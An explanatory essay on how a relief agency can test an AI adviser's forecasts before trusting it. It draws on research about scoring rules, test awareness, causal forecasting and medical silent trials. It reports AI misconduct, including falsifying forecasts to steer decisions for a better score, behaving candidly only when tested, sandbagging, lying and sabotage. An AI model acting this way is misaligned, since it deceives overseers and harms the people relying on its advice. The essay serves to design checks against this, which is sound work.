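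Suppose the adviser believes that the chance of success is 60% in the town and 10% in the hill village. If it says so, the agency chooses the town, and the adviser expects a Brier score of 0.24. If it instead says 5% for the town and 10% for the hill village, the agency chooses the hill village, and the adviser expects a score of 0.09. It expects a better (lower) score by steering the agency to a place where it believes the chance of failure is 90%, and nobody checks the false forecast for the town because the agency didn't choose it.

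Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this difficulty is hard to avoid. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), they found that no score that treats all options alike can reliably reward honesty if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. Oesterheld and colleagues report that later work found the score has to be aligned in some way with what the decision-maker values. For example, an adviser that scored better when more families received food would have less reason to prefer a predictable failure.

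Another solution is to choose at random some of the time. The agency could choose the site with the higher forecast with 90% probability and the other site with 10% probability, then divide the adviser's score by the probability of the choice it made. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that this scaling makes the expected score independent of how likely each option was. Both forecasts therefore count fully toward the adviser's expected score. Honest forecasts give an expected total of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, and saying 5% for the town raises it to about 0.63, which is much worse.

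To make this work, the agency would have to accept a 10% chance of deliberately putting its stock in the worse place, which would be hard to justify to the families. Randomising makes more sense for small, repeated choices, such as which of two similar routes one truck should take.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) partly avoids this drawback by scoring two forecasters against each other, so that one gains what the other loses. If steering the agency towards the hill village makes forecasting easier, it helps both forecasters equally, and neither gains an advantage. But this removes only the incentive to steer the agency for a better score, so it won't help if both forecasters take commission from the same depot owner.

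*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who care about the decision their forecasts inform. In its example, an expert in one division of a company misreports demand for certain products so that the company's research spending will favour her division. The paper presents scores that make honesty worthwhile for such experts. But offsetting an interest is difficult without some idea of its size, and the agency may not know what its adviser is trying to achieve.

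*Beyond Self-Resolution* also lists a remedy that the agency has already adopted, scoring outcomes that are settled before the decision. The June questions resolve before anyone signs a lease, so the adviser can't improve its score on them by influencing the choice of depot. But these questions don't directly test how much better the town depot would do than the one in the hill village.

### Behaving differently in a test

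An adviser that wanted to be honest only during tests would need to know when the agency was testing it. AI systems are becoming good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 AI models 746 records, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

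These figures show what models can do when asked directly, but not how often they notice a test without prompting or whether they act differently when they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity in each of six models differed between test prompts and real ones. A model may therefore register that it is being tested without mentioning it, although the difference in activity could also reflect superficial features of the prompts.

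There is some evidence that AI models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the testing organisation Apollo Research, which found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. They also cite several experiments in which models behaved differently on safety tests after researchers altered the internal signals linked to this awareness. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

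Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 project with Apollo Research, OpenAI tested its models for covert actions, which include lying, sabotage and sandbagging. Its o3 model took such actions in 13% of cases and its o4-mini model in 8.7%. Training the models to reason about a set of rules against scheming cut these rates to 0.4% and 0.3%. But OpenAI warns that the models may have become better at recognising tests, which could distort the results. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who worked on the project says that some of the training at least doubled the models' awareness of being tested.

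Deliberately forecasting badly in the trial would usually do limited harm, because the agency would merely reject an adviser it could have used. An adviser that is candid in the trial and misleads the agency afterwards is more dangerous.

Using real material makes a test harder to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a model write the next reply. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from a test. It labelled 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.38% for untouched real conversations. For traditional tests, the figure was 98.9% to 100%. GPT-5.2 seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The researchers work at OpenAI and were evaluating their own method,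 but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

A forecast trial also uses real material. The bridge, the traders and the roads office's log all exist, so the adviser won't find a clumsy detail that suggests the district is invented. But ten yes-or-no questions with deadlines and rules for resolving them look much like an exam. None of these studies measured how often AI systems recognise a live forecast trial, and the low figure for replayed conversations may not apply to one, so the agency should assume that its adviser will know it is being tested.

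That knowledge can't give the adviser skill it lacks, so a good score is still evidence that it understands the district. But the same knowledge lets the adviser recognize when it can safely stop being candid.

The agency can respond by never clearly ending the trial. After the leases begin, it can keep asking for forecasts as part of the adviser's ordinary work and score some of them without saying which. This conflicts with the advice to keep forecasts away from people who could act on them, so the staff should choose events that their own actions won't affect. For example, the dispatcher can ask each morning how likely the bridge road is to close that day, because sending a truck or holding it back won't affect whether the road closes.

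The staff can also compare what the adviser says in the two situations. For the sealed file, they ask it how likely the road is to close in August, even though the answer will come too late to count in the trial. A few days later, someone asks the same question in a fresh session while discussing the depot lease. If the adviser said 30% in the file and now says 10% without new information, the staff should find out why before they sign the lease.

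## Do accurate short-term forecasts show that the advice is sound?

Accurate short-term forecasts are only partial evidence that the advice is sound. Even if the adviser is honest, knows the district and has forecast June well, its recommendation also depends on what the agency's own actions would change, what happens in August and later, and whether the town is the right choice given both. Ordinary June forecasts don't directly test any of these.

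### From what will happen to what an action would change

Suppose the adviser recommends buying food locally, and the agency would need a third of the maize that reaches the town each month. The adviser forecast the June price accurately, but nobody bought that much maize in June, so its record doesn't show how well it can predict prices when the agency does.

The effect of the purchase depends on how traders and households respond. Suppose that for each 1% rise in price, traders bring s% more maize and households buy d% less. If the agency buys a% of the usual supply, the extra maize and the households' cutbacks must add up to a%, so the price rises by roughly a/(s + d) per cent. Let d be 0.5. If traders can easily fetch more maize, s might be 2, and the price rises by about 13%, from 50 to 57 shillings a kilo. If they can't fetch any because the lowland merchant has stopped lending, s is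 0 and the price rises by about 67%, to 83 shillings. Two advisers who disagreed about whether traders could fetch more maize could have given the same forecasts for June.

Asking the adviser what will happen "if we buy the maize" doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the question has two meanings. The adviser could answer with a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome in the cases where a condition holds, or with a causal forecast, which gives the probability of that outcome if somebody makes the condition hold.

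Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference between conditional and causal forecasts with an American election. Someone who wants to know whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would harm the economy might ask how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win. But a bad economy in 2026 could both help the Democrats win and last into 2027. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the economy has a 50% chance of being bad in 2026. The Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has an 80% chance of still being bad in 2027, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The conditional forecast of a bad economy in 2027 is then 60% if the Democrats win and 35% if they lose. The causal forecast is 50% either way, because the winner is assumed to have no effect.

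In symbols, let X be the victory, Y the bad economy in 2027 and z the state of the economy beforehand. Then

conditional: P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

causal: P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z),

where each sum runs over the possible states z, and do(X) means that someone brings X about. The conditional forecast gives more weight to the states in which the Democrats tend to win. The causal forecast weights each state by how likely it was in the first place. The second formula works only if z includes everything that affects both X and Y.

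Relief records can mislead in the same way. Agencies tend to open depots where they expect hunger, so an adviser that has read many such records could conclude that hunger is more likely where there is a depot.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that one can build a causal forecast from many conditional ones by adding the other relevant facts as conditions. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but not for an AI. At least one company is trying something similar, though no studies show how well it works. This method also can't account for facts the adviser doesn't know, such as the merchant who lends to the traders. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a tool that forecasts both branches of a condition together to keep them consistent. That should prevent careless contradictions, but a warning sign can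 still be mistaken for a cause in both branches.

AI systems may be worse at conditional questions than their general record suggests. According to the blog, the institute tested this in about 2025 and found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the concept. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it is only a reason for caution.

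The institute has published some results on causal questions, using a strategy game in which it can see what would have happened otherwise. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark based on Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. An AI model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen later. For causal questions, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy play on. They tried either making one civilisation a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury.

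All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered game more accurately, on average, when they knew about the change. The average gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a dummy condition that changed nothing. But its score rose to 0.360 when it had to forecast the effects of becoming a republic, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%.

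Lee and colleagues use this result to show that the model was reacting to the change itself and not merely to the word "if". The result also shows that a model can forecast a world reasonably well and then fail when someone intervenes in it. The researchers call these runs demonstrations, not a fully powered test. The models date from 2025, and Freeciv's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, unlike the district's traders.

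### From weeks to years

The June trial lasts three weeks, the stock has to be in the right place in August, and the lease on the town depot runs for a year. It is hard to test whether accuracy over three weeks carries over to the longer periods. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* explains why backtesting can't answer this question for very long periods. Checking a ten-year forecast today would require a model to forecast from ten years ago, and every current model has already learned what happened since.

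The evidence on forecasts over decades comes from human forecasters. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied experts' long-range forecasts of slow-moving features of world politics. Astral Codex Ten calls research on 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in this area, but notes that it covers only humans. Forecasts of slow-moving political features are also a poor guide to forecasts of maize prices or the number of displaced families, which can change within days.

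Simulated worlds let researchers test AI forecasts over longer periods without waiting. In the strategy game Freeciv, nine models' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Their worst-case forecasts were also too optimistic. At the longest range, the models estimated a level that each treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below, but about half of the treasuries ended up below it. An agency that sized its reserve stock by such a worst case would run short far more often than it expected.

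A model's success on real-world questions was a weaker guide to its success on these longer forecasts. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' rankings in Freeciv with their rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead, fell to 0.17 at 150 turns and rose to 0.48 at 210.

For some quantities, more capable models make better short-term forecasts but worse long-term ones. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for ranges of possible values in Freeciv instead of yes-or-no answers. Models with higher scores on general AI benchmarks gave more accurate forecasts at 30 turns (a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate ones at 210 turns (−0.42).

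The researchers traced this to growth that speeds up before the pattern breaks. Suppose 100 displaced families arrive in the town in the first week of June, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. An adviser that sees the doubling will forecast the rest of June well. If it assumes the doubling will continue, it will forecast 12,800 new families in the eighth week, which may be more than live in the district. A less capable model that missed the pattern would forecast June less accurately but might be closer in August.

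Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in historical measles data from American states, over periods much like the relief agency's. Given 12 weeks of case counts, the more capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead (0.64). Their advantage had disappeared by eight weeks ahead, and at 20 weeks they were worse (−0.41). An agency that chooses an adviser by its two-week forecasts could therefore choose the wrong one for the whole season.

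These figures come from models that saw only numbers, whereas the relief agency's adviser would have more information. When the researchers told the models that the data showed a communicable disease, the reversal at 20 weeks nearly vanished. But a similar hint about inflation in Brazil in the 1980s didn't help Claude Opus 4.6. It mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation, but still followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

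The reversal did not appear on yes-or-no questions, where the more capable models remained better. Merrill and colleagues therefore recommend scoring forecasts of whole ranges as well. If the agency asks in its trial only whether the clinic will report more than 50 cases of diarrhoea in a week, it won't learn that the adviser expects 5,000 by August. The staff can ask for the August range on 1 June, and then ask what would stop the growth and when. They won't be able to score the answer in time, but a local nurse can probably tell if it is absurd.

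### From predicting to choosing

An adviser might forecast everything correctly and still choose badly. Many developers assume that AI agents act more effectively when they predict their surroundings more accurately, and train them accordingly. Che, Yan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026).

The experiment used simulated household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in a garbage can. A small language model practised predicting what it would observe after each action. One version earned rewards for matching what happened after that action. A second earned rewards for matching what had happened after some unrelated action, so it learned false lessons about the household. For a third version, a virtual coin toss decided each reward. The table compares these three versions with the original model when all four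 could see a list of permitted actions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True results | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Mismatched results | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin tosses | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The model trained on mismatched results made much worse predictions than the original model, yet it completed three times as many tasks per attempt. In one case, it reasoned that heating the apple in the microwave wouldn't work, then did it and succeeded. When the researchers removed the list of permitted actions, the version trained on true results solved 53% of tasks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 71% for the mismatched version and 74% for the coin-toss version.

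Most of the improvement seems to have come from the practice itself. In all three versions, the model considered more alternatives before acting and spent much less time repeating itself. But true results helped a little on single attempts when the list was available, which is relevant to a relief agency because it gets only one attempt at placing its depots.

The audit used a 2024 model that is tiny by current standards. It also examined whether training in prediction improves action, a slightly different question from the agency's, which is whether an adviser that already predicts well also chooses well. Che and colleagues cite a Rubik's cube study by Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025) that found a closer link, in which models with a more accurate internal picture of the cube gained more from later training in solving it. Prediction may help more there because a Rubik's cube has fixed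 rules and one obvious goal. The audit still shows that an AI system's predictions and actions can improve separately, so the agency needs to check both.

On the day they get the advice, the staff can check whether it follows from the adviser's forecast. With the costs assumed earlier, the town is the better site only if the bridge road has less than a 20% chance of closing in August. If the adviser forecasts a 30% chance and still recommends the town, the recommendation doesn't follow from the forecast. The adviser may have another reason, such as a second road, and the staff should ask for it.

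*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. The survey, which covers over 400 works but has not been peer reviewed, describes three levels of ability. A "predictor" forecasts the next step, a "simulator" plays out whole sequences of possible actions before choosing one, and an "evolver" also revises its own model when its predictions fail. Most of the June questions test prediction, but choosing a depot requires simulation. The survey's definition is a proposal about what to measure, so the agency can't use it to estimate how often good predictors make bad choices.

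The agency could test the adviser's decisions directly by letting it plan some of the June deliveries. A coin toss would decide whether each truck follows the adviser's plan or the dispatcher's, and the staff would compare how many arrive on time under each. If 80% of trucks arrive on time under the adviser's plan and 60% under the dispatcher's, the agency would need about 79 trips under each plan for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a 5% significance test that allows for either plan being better. Eight trucks a day for three weeks would provide just enough trips, or too few if one flood delays all eight. A clear win would show only that the adviser is better at planning deliveries, which is a different skill from choosing where to put a depot.

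### Forecasting the effects of small actions

The agency can test the advice more directly by trying a small, reversible version of it and having the adviser forecast the result first. It could start by buying 3% of a week's supply in one market instead of a third of the maize. By the formula above, the price should rise by 1.2% if traders can easily bring in more maize and by 6% if they can't.

A purchase that small may be hard to learn from. If prices in such a market normally move up or down by about 5% in a week, the agency would need to repeat the purchase in about seven separate markets to reliably tell a 1.2% price rise from a 6% one. If it bought 10% of a week's supply, the two predicted rises would be 4% and 20%, and a single purchase would usually be enough to tell them apart. But if the traders couldn't restock, families in that market would pay 20% more for their food that week.

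The staff should choose the markets and weeks at random, so that where and when they buy doesn't depend on the state of the market. If they buy only where the traders' stores look full, prices will barely move, and an adviser that overestimates the traders will seem to be right. The agency would then have tested a conditional forecast when it needed a causal one. The staff should also compare the markets where they bought with similar ones where they didn't, since a fuel shortage could raise prices in both.

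Results from small actions may not hold for large ones. Traders might have enough maize in stock to cover a 10% purchase but run out long before the agency has bought a third. The agency can increase its purchases in steps, get a new forecast before each step, and stop if the price rises much more than the adviser predicted. It can also resell maize it doesn't need. Some actions, such as opening a depot, are harder to undo. Families who have moved to the town to be near the depot can't easily go home when it closes.

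Apart from the two changes in Freeciv, there is little published evidence on how well AI systems forecast the effects of small actions, so the agency shouldn't assume that an adviser with a good record on ordinary questions will forecast these effects well. Every such test also happens before August, so it shows how well the adviser understands cause and effect more than how well it can predict the distant future.

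### Checking distant forecasts for consistency

For forecasts that won't resolve in time, the staff can at least check whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose they ask the adviser three questions in separate sessions. It puts the chance that the bridge road closes in August at 30%, the chance that the traders run out of grain if the road closes at 40%, and the chance that both happen at 25%. The first two answers imply that the third should be 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, so the staff know on 1 June that at least one of the three is wrong.

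Forecasters who pass such checks tend to be more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten rules of this kind on AI models from 2024, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of their two measures of inconsistency is the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the contradictory forecasts. They calculated the correlation between this measure and the models' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the more consistent models were more accurate.

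| Rule | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities, used in the bridge example, was among the best guides to accuracy. The simplest rule was unreliable, and on the news questions, models that followed it more closely tended to be less accurate. The results come from only a few models, and the better ones may have been both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. Scores on a general knowledge exam also correlated with accuracy, but less strongly (0.55 and 0.38).

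Consistency is also easy to fake. A forecaster who always says 50% passes several of the rules. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or satisfy the other rules better. Training an adviser to pass these checks could therefore make the checks worthless.

FutureSearch's newer test checks forecasts for contradictions of common sense as well as logic. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are consistent with the rules of probability, but they implausibly imply a seven-in-eight chance that Russia will invade Austria if it invades any European country other than Ukraine. An AI reviewer read each agent's forecasts, adjusted those that didn't fit together, and recorded how far it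 moved them. It worked in order of forecast date, so each adjustment drew only on questions that the agent could already have seen.

The test covered nine AI agents from 2026 and 1,430 questions. The average adjustment ranged from 0.96 percentage points per question for the most consistent agent, which was also the most accurate, to 2.04 points for the least consistent, which was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across the agents was 0.85. The adjustments improved every agent's Brier score, but by 0.0031 at most, and only four of the gains were statistically significant.

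FutureSearch tested its own method on a small group of agents, using questions that resolved within weeks or months. It argues that the method should work just as well for questions about the next 30 years, because it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. The calculation may work as well for those questions, but nobody has shown that more consistent agents are also more accurate over such long periods.

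One false assumption can easily make a set of forecasts consistent but wrong. An adviser that believes the town's traders will restock after a flood will forecast steady prices, busy stalls and little need for outside grain. These forecasts agree with each other, but they will all be wrong if the merchant stops lending. The company argues that this can rarely happen, since every forecast would have to be reasonable by itself and all of them would have to err in a coordinated direction, but the flood forecasts meet both conditions. Consistency is therefore only a weak reason to trust the adviser's view of August, though contradictions would be a good reason to distrust it.

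### What a success or a failure is worth

A bad result in June can do more damage to the case for the town depot than a good result can do to help it. Suppose the agency starts out 70% confident that the adviser understands the district as it is now. If it does, the agency thinks there is a 70% chance that it is also right about the effects of the agency's actions. If it is right about both, there is an 80% chance that its picture will hold through August, and if that is true too, a 90% chance that its recommendation follows. Multiplying the four gives a 35% chance that the advice is sound. (The advice might still turn out well by luck.)

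If the June results favour the adviser by 20 to 1, the agency's confidence that it understands the district rises from 70% to about 98%, but the chance that the advice is sound rises only to 49%. If the results go against the adviser by 20 to 1, that chance falls to about 5%. This applies only to forecasts that the recommendation depends on, since an adviser that is wrong about the bank's opening hours may still be right about the depot.

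More June questions would hardly help after a good result, because even complete certainty that the adviser understands the district would raise the chance that the advice is sound only from 49% to 50%. If test purchases raised the agency's confidence in the adviser's grasp of effects from 70% to 90%, that chance would rise to about 63%.

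## What has happened where systems had to predict before being relied on?

Medicine comes closest to having an established forecast trial. Some hospitals run a new AI system on their current patients, record its predictions, and hide those predictions from the doctors and nurses treating them. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. They usually call this a silent trial, but *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation".

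Hospitals do this for the same reason as the relief agency, but they get new patients every day. Hospitals can therefore score hundreds of predictions in the time the agency waits for ten answers.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay* describes a typical case. Researchers ran a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London for the first six months of 2024. It predicted how long each patient admitted to the heart services would stay, and the researchers stored all 1,052 predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. *Development of a machine learning model* describes a trial closer to the agency's problem, in which a British hospital trust used a model to forecast how many intensive care beds its surgical patients would need. The model made new forecasts every day, and the researchers compared those made three days before an operation with those made on the day. The agency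 could similarly ask the adviser on 1 June, and again on 14 June, for predictions about 21 June.

### A failure caused by a file format

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to estimate which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. Most swelling goes away without an operation, but doctors may scan a child for years and order painful tests before they know whether surgery is needed.

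The model's AUROC was 0.90 on old images held back from training. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

From August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At the cut-off the researchers had chosen, the model classified all 523 kidneys as blocked.

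The researchers suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, the proportion of blockages on each side of the body had changed, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

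That figure was probably too high, because the researchers had tried several repairs on the same patients and kept the one that worked. So they retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 202 other patients, where the AUROC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of the blocked kidneys but cleared only 54% of the others. By those figures, about one in five of the kidneys it flagged would have needed surgery.

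The relief agency's adviser could make a similarly simple mistake, such as reading the price of a sack of maize as the price of a kilo. Its price forecasts will then fail even if it understands the traders perfectly. The staff should look for errors like this before deciding that the adviser misunderstands the district. After fixing one, they can find out whether the fix worked only by asking the adviser new questions.

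### How often performance falls

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI systems do worse in a silent trial than in earlier tests. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of what happens to medical AI after its development. They found only 18 eligible studies, and a handful of these used silent or shadow testing. They report that strong results on old data "frequently did not persist" in later tests, but the studies varied too much to calculate a rate.

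In one of the 18 studies, Schinkel and colleagues monitored a model in real time without showing clinicians its output, and its performance stayed stable even though the clinical context changed.

In some fields, few studies include a live test. *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches* found that only two of 37 studies reported any testing in real time. One gave too little detail to judge. In the other, the share of variation in blood glucose that the model explained fell only slightly, from 98.9% to 98.4%.

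### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic patient records, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Hospitals commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all stays.

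According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of the model gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The same model was useful in one hospital and slightly worse than guessing in another, so a third hospital could not have used an average to predict how well it would work there.

One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order adds little. The agency's adviser would have the same fault if it predicted a road closure only after the roads office had announced it.

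Epic released a second version in 2022 and let each hospital system adjust it using local records. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Nobody had yet published an independent test of the new version across several hospital systems.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, supplied that test. They studied 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts that staff saw, while the old one ran silently in the background. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version did better at every site. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the score at which the new version would catch 60% of the sepsis cases at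 each one:

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer cases than it intended. The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic says the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model would have caught only about 42% of all cases there.

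Another reason the new version's scores may be somewhat inflated is that Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. A silent trial would have avoided this problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and couldn't switch them off.

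### Language models

Most of these systems predict one narrow thing, such as sepsis or the length of a hospital stay. Silent trials of language models appear to be much less common. El Arab and colleagues classified the language-model studies in their review as pre-deployment safety tests, and none as evidence from live monitoring.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, ran a silent trial of a system that uses several language-model agents to read doctors' notes and find side effects of a type of cancer treatment. They measured its performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system raises false alarms or misses real cases. On 263 old notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. In the silent trial, on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, it scored 0.72 for current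 side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The second test covered more kinds of judgement, so the two scores for current side effects are only roughly comparable. The researchers had expected some decline because doctors' notes and the mix of patients change over time.

This is a useful precedent for testing language models, but the system only reports what is in the notes and doesn't forecast events or recommend treatments. Firms and government departments may privately run silent trials of AI systems that do recommend actions, but there is no well-known published example for the relief agency to copy.

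### Turning results into decisions

A trial can protect people only if those in charge decide what the results will mean before seeing them. Kwong and colleagues set their model's cut-off to catch 90% of blocked kidneys because the clinicians agreed that missing one would be especially harmful. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds that experts widely recommend monitoring AI systems after adoption but leave it unclear which results should trigger action and how often to check. In one group of implementation frameworks it discusses, 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

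The agency can write its rule before 1 June. If the likelihood ratio reaches 20 to 1 in the adviser's favour, the agency will put most of its stock in the town. If it falls to 1 to 20, the agency will ignore the adviser and follow the local driver's plan. If the ratio stays between the two, the agency will lease the town depot for one month and keep half the stock on trucks. The middle case deserves the most thought, because ten questions will often produce a ratio in that range even if the adviser is good.

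Hospitals also extend their reliance in stages. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* makes the silent trial the second stage and requires researchers to test the system on deliberately difficult images before moving to the third. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British team that used its silent trial to choose the system's settings and prepare the safety case for using it. In another study from El Arab and colleagues' review, Thomas and colleagues had consultants read scans a second time to find cases that a system already in use had missed.

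Each stage of testing can reveal faults that the previous one couldn't. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that a test on another hospital's old records shows whether a model works on different patients. A silent trial also shows whether its data arrive on time and whether it would raise too many alerts. But a silent trial can't show whether the system saves time or improves care, because nobody acts on the predictions. Researchers need a study in which staff see the output to measure those effects.

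For the relief agency, the second stage might be a month of following the adviser's plan for a quarter of the stock. Staff could then discover problems that no question asked in June would reveal, such as a recommendation that arrives after the trucks have left.

Some advisers that predict poorly can be corrected instead of rejected. El Arab and colleagues describe a study by Chi and colleagues in which a model's calibration deteriorated while its discrimination stayed fairly stable. An adviser with that fault can still rank roads by risk, even if its percentages are wrong. If events it gives an 80% chance happen only 65% of the time, the staff can keep its ranking and adjust the numbers. They would need far more than ten answers to estimate the adjustment, and new questions to check that it helped.

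### When acting on a forecast spoils the score

Once people act on a system's predictions, an accurate system can look inaccurate. El Arab and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found this in medical AI. If a model warns that a patient is in danger, and the patient recovers because doctors step in, the warning appears in the record as a false alarm.

Suppose the adviser gives each of 20 villages a 70% chance of running out of grain, and 14 would in fact run out without help. The agency sends grain to all 20 and prevents ten of the shortages, so only four villages run out. If nobody had acted, the adviser's Brier score would have been 0.21. On the recorded outcomes, the score is 0.41, much worse than if the adviser had always said 50%.

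The damage is greater if the developer then trains the adviser on those outcomes, because the adviser could learn that villages like these are usually safe and stop warning about them. Kim and colleagues showed that monitoring that accounts for this feedback can prevent harmful retraining. The agency should therefore record which shortages it tried to prevent and keep them out of the ordinary score. It can also ask the adviser for a second forecast that assumes the planned delivery goes ahead. If the delivery happens, staff can score that forecast fairly.

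### Testing again after a change

An adviser that has learned from the trial's outcomes needs another test, because its first score measured an earlier version. The new test needs different questions, since the adviser now has the answers to the June ones. Kwong and colleagues faced the same problem and used new patients for their second trial.

How thorough the new test should be depends on what changed. If the staff only add the June results to the adviser's papers, the adviser is using new information as any forecaster would, and a short list of July questions may be enough. If the developer has retrained the model, the agency should assume that its behaviour could have changed on any subject. An adviser that underestimated the risk to the bridge road might now predict closures on every road in the district. The July list should therefore include subjects the adviser got right in June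 as well as those it got wrong.

The agency can also keep the old version running silently, as the four health systems did with Epic's first model. If both versions answer the same July questions, the staff can see whether the update helped.

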